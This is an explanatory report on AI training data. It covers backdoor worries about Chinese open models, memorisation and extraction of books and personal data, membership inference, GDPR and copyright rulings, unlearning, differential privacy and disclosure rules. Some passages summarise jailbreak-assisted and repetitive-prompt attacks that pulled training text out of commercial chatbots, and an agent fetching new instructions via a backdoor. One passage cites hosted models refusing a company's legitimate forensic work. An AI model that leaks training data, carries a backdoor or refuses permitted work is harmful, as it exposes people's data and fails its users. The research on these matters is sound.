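This is a good argument for keeping an inventory of models, which the report recommends, but it applies to models from any country. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on security, because a manufacturer may be able to update its equipment remotely, whereas a downloaded model is a fixed file. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US-based provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so Alibaba doesn't need to handle the conversations. But local hosting doesn't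 remove a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' experiment shows how an agent running a fixed model could still fetch new instructions if it has internet access.

The report's five main findings do not include the discovery of a backdoor, and much of the evidence in its foreword concerns other dangers. The chairmen cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That is misuse of a model by its user, and a ban on Chinese models at American companies would not have prevented it. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities by training on those models' answers, which also does not support the case for hidden sabotage.

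The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that American security could suffer if companies and universities could no longer test and use Chinese open models. It cites a company that first tried hosted models to investigate a cyberattack and found that their safeguards blocked its forensic work, while the attacker faced no such limits. Researchers can also examine an open-weight model's parameters for backdoors, which they can't do with most leading American models.

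A model's nationality matters most when the concern is deliberate tampering by its developer or pressure from the developer's government. The chairmen have reason to worry about that, since outsiders would struggle to detect it. Nationality matters much less for poisoned data that a stranger plants on the web, because American and Chinese developers can crawl the same pages. A buyer also has to consider what the model will be used for. A model that sorts support requests and has no internet access could do limited damage even with a backdoor, while a coding agent with access to a company's servers could do a great deal, wherever it was trained.

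## What can a finished model reveal about its training data?

Training leaves traces in a model even when nobody has tampered with the data. A user can sometimes get the model to repeat a passage of its training text word for word, and a researcher may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the data. Both matter to people whose private details were on a web page that a developer collected, and to authors whose books a developer copied.

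### How does a model come to store text?

Most of what a model learns is general. It can complete "The train leaves at half past" with a plausible hour without storing a timetable, because it has learned how people write about trains. In memorisation, by contrast, the model has stored a particular passage closely enough to reproduce it.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model had clearly learned a novel's story but did not reproduce its words. When the researchers tried to extract the text of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote a scene with the right characters and a similar plot, but no passage long enough to count as copied.

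A model produces text one token at a time, so the chance that it reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the chances for each token:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $c$ is the text the user supplies and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the passage. If a passage has 50 tokens, or about 38 words, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.98, the chance that it outputs the whole passage is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Someone who asked three times would expect to get the passage about once. At 0.90 per token the chance falls to about 0.5%, and at 0.50 to roughly one in a quadrillion. Most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways, so a model rarely assigns such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row unless it has stored them.

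The same probability equals $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the model's average loss per token on the passage. Training reduces this loss, which makes the passage easier to reproduce.

Repetition strengthens the effect, because each time a passage occurs, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to reproduce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, saw this with Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages Phi 4 could reproduce from one such book, *We Were Eight Years in Power*, were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably learned them from the many websites that repeat them.

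Larger models also memorise more, since they have more parameters to store detail in. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was trained on Books3, a collection that includes *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and had memorised most of that book. The 8-billion-parameter version had memorised much less of it.

A model gains more from storing distinctive text than ordinary text. It can get better at predicting "Thank you for your e-mail" by learning how people write letters, but it can only get better at predicting a random serial number by storing that number, just as it has to learn each person's birthday separately.

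These findings do not allow anyone to predict reliably what a model will memorise. Cooper and colleagues say that researchers do not fully understand why models store some texts and not others.

### What have researchers extracted?

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a particular piece of its training data. Successful extraction proves that the model memorised the text, but the model may also have memorised text that attempts fail to extract.

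In the best-known early experiment, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text. They picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. A few of the memorised strings each appeared in only one training document, so a model can memorise text that doesn't appear on many websites.

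In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to hold conversations rather than continue documents. An odd, repetitive prompt made the model abandon its usual behaviour, and about $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Post-training for conversation had made the memorised text harder to reach but had not removed it. The researchers could not see OpenAI's training data so, according to Ahmed and colleagues, they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

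#### Books in open-weight models

To measure how much of a specific book a model stores, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, at each step giving the model 50 tokens of the text and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

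The table shows what share of each of two books is in passages the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, or at least once in two attempts. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
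| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size can't explain why the newer one stored so much more of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The text may have appeared more often in the newer model's training data. *Sandman Slim* also doesn't fit the pattern for size, because Pythia, the smallest of the three models, had stored slightly more of it than the others at the stricter threshold.

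Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from Books3, yet it had stored nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average is therefore little help to an author who wants to know about one book. Companies have used low averages in court to argue that memorisation is a rare fault. This is true of most books, but models have memorised large parts of a few.

The method gives the model a lot of help by supplying 50 tokens of the real text at every point, and a person who already has that text hardly needs the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one go. Given only the first few words, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy.

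To check for false alarms, researchers tested Llama models on books published after training ended. In the most fully described example, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. The threshold of one in 1,000 is therefore very cautious, and the results probably understate how much the models had stored.

#### Books from commercial models

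Commercial models are harder to test because users can't see token probabilities and developers add safeguards against copying. Ahmed and colleagues tried anyway in August and September 2025, with 13 books and four models. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share of the book recovered | Cost, without the jailbreak |
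|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. The longest single passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended, so the method is very unlikely to count good guesses as copying.

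The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and reported the run that worked best. GPT-4.1 usually refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect a better safeguard rather than less memorisation. The choice of books also made extraction more likely to succeed, since the earlier study had found most of them heavily memorised in Llama. Even so, most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book.

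Three of the four researchers had worked on the study of open-weight models, so independent confirmation would be useful. All four commercial models are also now old. The researchers told the developers about the problem in September 2025 and found 90 days later that the method still worked on some of the systems.

#### Why personal data is a different case

These experiments on famous books could greatly overstate the risk that a model will reveal an ordinary person's private details. Many websites quote *Harry Potter*, while a person's home address may appear on one page or none.

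Tests that count only long passages could understate how much training data a model can reveal, because they miss short personal details such as phone numbers. At the same probability per token, a shorter string is more likely to appear in full because the model has to reproduce fewer tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.90, a ten-token phone number has a 35% chance of appearing in full, compared with 0.5% for a 50-token passage.

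It is also harder to show that a model memorized a short detail. A model is very unlikely to guess a named person's ten-digit number by chance, but it would guess the person's month of birth correctly about once in 12 attempts.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues looked for personal details in text produced by ChatGPT and found memorised ones in 16.9% of the outputs they examined. They obtained those outputs with an attack designed to release training text, so the figure does not measure how often ChatGPT revealed personal data in normal use. The model they tested is also several generations old.

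### Can anyone tell whether a record was in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a record was in the training data, without trying to recover its contents. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model on letters to its HIV patients, anyone who can confirm that a certain man's letter was among them has learned his diagnosis, even if the model never reproduces any of it.

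Most attacks rely on models giving higher probabilities, and so lower losses, to text from their training data, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024). In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold.

A common measure of success is the attacker's advantage:

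$$\text{advantage} = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. The attack's advantage is the first rate minus the second, so an attack that flags 60 of 100 members and 50 of 100 non-members has an advantage of 0.10. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1.

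Two attacks with the same advantage can pose very different risks. One that flags 10 of 100 members and no non-members also scores 0.10, but everyone it flags was in the data. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy and AUC, the two measures most studies report, don't reflect how much a model has memorised. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper calls for a benchmark that combines several measures.

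Attacks that try to tell whether a document was in a large language model's training data have often done little better than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model may see each document only once among a huge number of others, so one document leaves little trace. Documents that were in the training data also resemble documents that were not. A news report that was not in the data may share most of its phrases with a dozen that were, so it is unclear what "not in the data" means for someone worried about a leak.

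#### Badly matched comparisons

Some attacks seemed to work well because researchers had tested them on poorly matched groups of texts. Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on, so they have to guess which texts were in the training data. With one popular test set, WikiMIA, researchers assumed that Wikipedia articles from before 2023 were in the training data and later ones were not. An attack can do well on this test by recognising recent events or vocabulary, without detecting whether the model was trained on an article.

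*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) instead compared members and non-members drawn from the same source. In that comparison, the AUC of one attack varied between 0.4 and 0.7 depending on which random sample the researchers used. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so an attack with such variable results is not much use for auditing a company.

*SoK* (2024), a review of the field, used an even simpler check, a classifier based only on the words in each text, not on the language model. The review found strong differences between the supposed members and non-members in all six datasets it examined. If a program can pass a test without access to the model, the test can't show what the model reveals about its training data.

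*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that the problem goes beyond careless experiments. To prove that a developer used one of its articles, a newspaper has to know how often the attack wrongly flags similar articles that the developer did not use. But the developer may have collected everything the newspaper published. Nobody could then calculate the false positive rate, however good the attack is, because there would be no suitable unused articles to test.

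A data owner can create a fair comparison by planning ahead. For example, a publisher can pick one random string from a million possibilities, hide it in its pages, and use the other 999,999 as the comparison. Extracting a long, unique passage from the model also gives stronger evidence, because such a passage is very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the model file. People could demand that the developer delete or correct what the file holds about them, and a company that downloaded the file would take on legal duties too. If the model contains no personal data, the law still covers the training dataset, users' prompts and the model's answers, but not the file.

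Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations between them into numbers, and no single number refers to a person. On this view, people can object to an answer that mentions them but have no rights over the model. A developer that trained on personal data unlawfully would have broken the law, but another company could still lawfully use the model.

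The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, for an opinion on the question. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB (2024) disagreed with Hamburg. The lawyer Varytimidou quotes it as saying that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately.

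Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

- someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone could obtain such data through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident.

The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It can look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, tests of the model's resistance to attacks, and the developer's records. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the opinion does not cover special categories of data, such as health records.

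The extraction experiments support the EDPB's approach. Hamburg is right that no parameter is a record about a person, but no parameter is a copy of *1984* either, and Llama 3.1 can still reproduce the book. Hamburg's view is more plausible for a detail that appeared once in a huge dataset and that no attack has recovered.

The EDPB's test is hard to apply, however, because it sets no number for an acceptable likelihood. Even a chance of one in 1,000 per attempt could matter for a popular service that answers many millions of prompts a day. Weak tests could also mislead a regulator. A developer might present a failed membership inference attack as proof of anonymity when a better attack would have succeeded. A badly matched comparison could also make a harmless model appear to leak training data.

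A regulator and a court have since refined the test but not settled it. In July 2025 the French authority, CNIL, published guidance on how developers can assess a model, and suggested that strong filters around the model might be enough to keep a system outside the GDPR. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that did not involve AI, that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A company that only hosts a model might rely on that ruling, but it would help little if the model outputs people's full names.

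### Does a model contain copies of works?

Copyright law raises a similar question: whether a model can itself be an infringing copy of works in its training data. Cooper and colleagues note that a court could in principle order a developer to destroy such a model, because courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. In November 2025, two courts reached apparently opposite answers to this question within a week.

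| | *Getty Images v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November 2025 |
| Works | Photographs | Nine German song lyrics |
| Model | Stable Diffusion, which generates images | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Legal question | Is the model an "infringing copy" that Stability imported into the UK? | Is memorisation in the model a reproduction? |
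| Answer | No | Yes |

In the London case, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (High Court, 2025), Getty dropped its main copyright claims at the end of the trial. That left the argument that bringing the model into the UK was like importing pirated goods. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it, finding that the model does not store Getty's works and that its parameters are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

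The music rights society GEMA had much more direct evidence in a Munich case. Its lawyers switched off ChatGPT's web search and asked it simple questions, such as what a certain song's lyrics were. The answers reproduced the lyrics with some changes. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that comparing such answers with the originals was enough to prove memorisation. It also held that a work spread across a model's parameters is still physically fixed there, even if nobody can point to a separate file containing the lyrics.

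German law allows some copying for text and data mining. The court applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to copies in the model. A developer could therefore collect lyrics lawfully and still infringe copyright if its model memorised them. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers. A user who deliberately provokes a copy may be responsible instead, but GEMA's prompts were too simple for that. OpenAI could object that some of the tests used customised versions of ChatGPT that GEMA's lawyers had described as experts able to recite lyrics in full.

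The two courts could both be right about the facts. A language model can store most of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so the Munich court could find stored lyrics where the London court found no stored photographs. Their general descriptions of models are harder to reconcile. The London judge contrasted learned patterns with stored copies, while the Munich court accepted that a set of parameters can be both. The experiments on books fit the Munich description better, at least for language models.

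#### The appeals and later cases

Both decisions are under appeal. Mrs Justice Smith explains in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that she allowed Getty to appeal because the point was "both novel and important". The case was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Even if Getty wins, the effect might be limited. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of the model enters the UK, while the web version stays on servers abroad. A developer could then avoid liability by giving British users online access to a model without letting them download it.

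OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025 (MME, 2026). The lower court has since extended its reasoning to music. On 31 July 2026 it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again treated memorisation as copying that the data mining exception does not cover. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the judgment as the first European ruling that training carried out entirely outside the EU can lead to liability under German copyright law. CMS notes that this judgment is not final either.

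The EU's Court of Justice may give some guidance in a Hungarian case, C-250/25, which the Munich court referred to in its OpenAI judgment. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. A ruling on responses would not necessarily decide whether the model itself is a copy.

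Ahmed and colleagues count two US decisions on language models by January 2026. Both found that training can be fair use, within limits, and both noted that the authors who sued had not shown the models could output substantial parts of their books. Extraction experiments could provide that evidence for some authors. But they also make it harder for thousands of authors to sue as a group, because a model may have stored one author's novel and hardly a sentence of another's.

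## How is training data protected, and how much is disclosed about it?

The surest way to stop a model from revealing a record is to keep the record out of its training data. In 2024 developers told GAO that they try to exclude sensitive material, although each of their three main sources contains some. Public web pages list home addresses. The licensed data developers want most includes conversations that capture human emotion, which are often private. User prompts include medical histories and company accounts.

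Developers don't want to remove all personal information from training data. Some models learn from it how names and addresses fit into sentences, and a model trained on nothing about public figures could not answer questions about them. Developers therefore have to decide which personal information to remove, and GAO could not check how well they followed those decisions.

### Removing data before training

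The least selective safeguard is to leave out whole websites, such as those that collect personal information. This takes little computation, since a program only has to compare web addresses with a list. But it misses copies of those pages on other sites, as well as personal details on pages that nobody would think to list, such as a sports club's newsletter.

Developers can also search the remaining text for personal details. An expert told GAO that e-mail addresses are easier to remove than identification numbers. E-mail addresses have an @ sign followed by a domain name, so a short search pattern finds nearly all of them. A nine-digit identification number looks like a part number or an order number. Deleting every nine-digit number will therefore damage product catalogues, but deleting only those near the words "social security" will miss many identification numbers.

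Search patterns cannot catch a phrase like "the only dentist in the village, who had depression last spring", which contains no name or number but still identifies the dentist to her neighbours. Experts whom GAO consulted for its 2026 privacy audit warned that AI makes this problem worse, because it can combine separate datasets and re-identify people in anonymised data.

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and deduplication reduces this repetition. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication works best on exact or nearly exact copies. If 40 differently worded pages give the same phone number, all 40 instances of the number stay in the data because no page duplicates another.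 Developers also repeat some documents on purpose because they consider them especially useful.

### Access, separation and opt-outs

Access controls limit which employees and programs can read a dataset. One developer told GAO that it keeps interactions with data secure and isolated. These measures help prevent theft and unauthorized access by staff, but they don't affect what the finished model repeats to a customer.

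Keeping customer data out of training gives stronger protection, because a model can't memorise a document it never trained on. A developer can promise a business customer that it will not train its shared models on the customer's data, but the promise covers only the business account. An employee who pastes the same document into a personal chatbot account gets the consumer terms. A company can also expose its own data by fine-tuning a model on all its files, including payroll, and then letting every employee use it. The experts on GAO's panel called this a problem of disentangling, because sensitive data is hard to separate from a product that already contains it.

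#### What happens to users' conversations?

Consumers get weaker protection than businesses. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' conversations by default.

In August 2025 Anthropic, which had previously been more restrictive, asked users of its free and paid consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". It said it would keep data for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they didn't. At the end of 2025, OpenAI also trained on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Gemini users who didn't want Google to train on their conversations also had to give up their saved chat history. All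 three companies excluded their main business products from training by default.

Default settings matter a great deal because most people never change them. Opting out also applies only to future training, so it doesn't undo the effect of conversations already used to train a model. And people often share information about others. A woman who asks a chatbot how to support a friend with cancer can opt out, but the friend doesn't know the information was shared.

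#### Can website owners opt out?

A website owner can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. The owner has to know each crawler's name, and a crawler can ignore the request. Even if every crawler obeys, the owner can't control copies on other sites or in existing archives.

### Can a developer make a model forget?

If someone objects to a record in the training data after training has finished, the only certain remedy is to delete the record and retrain the model without it. For a leading model, this means repeating all of pre-training, even if the record is only one person's address.

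Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. The simplest reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text while continuing it on other text:

$$\min_\theta \; -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The program raises the loss on the text to forget, which makes the model less likely to produce it, and keeps the loss low on everything else. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second aim. The model's general ability suffers if $\lambda$ is too small, and the model may retain the unwanted text if it is too large.

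It is hard to show that unlearning has removed text from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several unlearning methods. With methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and about 83% after the researchers compressed them to four bits per parameter. This compression rounds each parameter to one of 16 values, and unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often erased the change. Users of open-weight models routinely compress them this way to save memory, so they could undo the unlearning without meaning to.

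A developer can instead install a filter that blocks answers containing a particular person's details. This is quick and often good enough for a chatbot on the developer's own servers. But the data remains in the model's parameters, and people who download the model don't get the filter.

### What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model, so nobody has to decide which records are sensitive. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

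$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and we ignore $\delta$, including one record can make any outcome at most $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely. For example, if a model trained without a patient's file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stating her diagnosis by guessing, training with her file can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000.

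At $\varepsilon = 0$, no record would have any effect and the model would learn nothing. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak formal guarantee, although real attacks may achieve much less than this limit.

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how the training program learns from each batch of examples. Every example calls for a certain adjustment to the parameters, $g_i$. The program shortens any adjustment longer than a limit $C$, adds them up, and adds random noise before it averages them:

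$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The limit stops an unusual example from having an outsized effect, and the noise hides whether any one example was used. $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The program adds noise to the whole sum, so a larger batch dilutes the noise but takes more computing power.

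#### What it cost in VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon \leq 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so including one sequence in training can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny additional probability $\delta$. Training used about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps, or some 53 trillion tokens in total, which is roughly four passes through the training data.

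The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Google model of similar size and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | What it tests | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | School science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

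Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Recall of facts suffered most. Privacy does not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which is also a newer design.

In return, they detected no memorisation. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed small differences. All the ordinary Gemma models they tested had reproduced some of their training text.

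The guarantee covers a single sequence, but one person's details may appear in several. If they appear in $k$ sequences, the bound on those sequences' combined effect weakens to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and five sequences, the factor is again about 22,000. Sinha and colleagues included some documents up to seven times and counted each repetition separately, so the factor for a sequence that occurs seven times could reach 1.2 million. Deduplication therefore still matters with differential privacy, and a buyer should ask what counts as a record before comparing two products' values of $\varepsilon$.

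#### A private model may invent more

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained with differential privacy make up rare facts rather than saying less about them. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of the claims the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, a differentially private model, and 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 2, which had the same mix of training data as VaultGemma but twice as many parameters, reached 50.3%. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although OpenAI had released it before any of these articles existed.

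Adding noise during training seems to flatten the model's probabilities, which makes wrong continuations more likely. This fits the theory that models invent answers about facts they have rarely seen. Training doesn't distinguish public facts from private ones, so the noise hides a public fact that appears once, such as a councillor's birthday, almost as well as it hides a patient's.

Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy did less damage. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model on articles about recent AI products. It scored 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ the model had gained no measurable accuracy from them. It kept most of what it had learned in pre-training. A language model did the scoring and often disagreed with human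 raters on whether the source supported a claim. However, the raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without privacy protection, it learned a fact that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, GPT-2 learned none of them. These thresholds don't hold for every model, since VaultGemma recalled some trivia at $\varepsilon = 2$, probably because of its very large batches.

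Differential privacy therefore suits some tasks much better than others. A hospital could use it to teach a model how doctors word discharge letters, because thousands of letters share the same style. It would work poorly for teaching a model which drugs interact, if each interaction appears in only a few records.

Buyers also need a way to check sellers' promises. NIST gives the example of a vendor who says its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. President Biden's executive order on AI required NIST to write guidance on judging such claims. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) about six weeks after President Trump revoked the order.

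### How did GAO review the US government's own privacy rules?

For its March 2026 audit, GAO first asked experts what can go wrong when organisations use AI of any kind. It held a three-day online panel in January 2025 with 12 people, three each from federal agencies, universities, non-profit groups and industry. One was Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy. From the transcripts, GAO's staff listed ten risks, such as re-identification and the use of data for a purpose its owner never agreed to, and 13 challenges in dealing with those risks.

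GAO then dropped three challenges that it considered outside the power of the White House budget office, OMB. These were gaps in the law, the slowness of legislation and a widespread belief that privacy is unattainable. It compared the other ten with five OMB documents and gave each a rating, which two analysts had to agree on:

- **Fully addressed (two challenges).** OMB's guidance covered the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of expanding AI systems while protecting privacy.
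- **Partially addressed (eight challenges).** These included the lack of privacy tools, the lack of measures of success, poor public understanding, and the trade-off between privacy and performance.

GAO gave no challenge its lowest rating, "not addressed", but it required little for the middle rating. It counted the trade-off between privacy and performance as partially covered, even though OMB only told agencies to monitor how well their AI systems perform and gave no specifics on how much privacy protections might reduce performance. The top rating also applies only to the text of the guidance, not to what agencies have done. For example, it doesn't show whether agencies that were urged to recruit AI specialists have found any.

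GAO recommended that OMB give agencies examples of known privacy risks to consider when they update their policies. It also recommended that OMB issue guidance, or arrange for agencies to share information, on the eight weak points, which include how to keep sensitive data separate and which privacy tools to use. OMB did not comment on the draft. Its deadline for agencies to update their policies was in December 2025, three months before the audit came out, so agencies that met it did so without those examples.

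The ten challenges depend on who was on the panel, and GAO calls its list non-exhaustive. A panel of hospital administrators might have listed different challenges. The central finding, however, doesn't depend much on the panel, because anyone can check that OMB, in its main AI memo, tells agencies to protect privacy but doesn't describe the risks.

### What must developers disclose about training data?

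In 2024, an expert told GAO that developers had become less open about their training data. Since then, the EU, California and China have introduced rules on disclosing information about this data to different audiences.

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 | China's GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The public | The regulator |
| What the developer provides | A summary of training content on an official template | A high-level summary of its datasets | Evidence that the data passed sample checks |
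| In force | August 2025 for new models | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Enforcement | Fines possible since August 2026 | No penalty in the law itself | Review before public launch |

#### The European template

The template, from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers the types of data, the main public datasets, the names of the developer's crawlers and the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. Developers can say less about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. They have to publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, no later than its launch in the EU. For models on the market before August 2025, the deadline is August 2027.

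Few developers published summaries of their training content early. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five to assess by 12 January 2026. Two of the three work with the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin on a public tracker. AIAL had found 39 summaries by 7 August, days after enforcement began, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek now have them too. The threat of fines seems to have increased at least the number of summaries.

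Their quality is lower. AIAL grades each summary on transparency and on how useful it is to people who want to enforce their rights:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

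In August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers couldn't tell which pages it contained. AIAL also objects to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" filter illegal content in a certain way, because readers can't tell whether the company did so.

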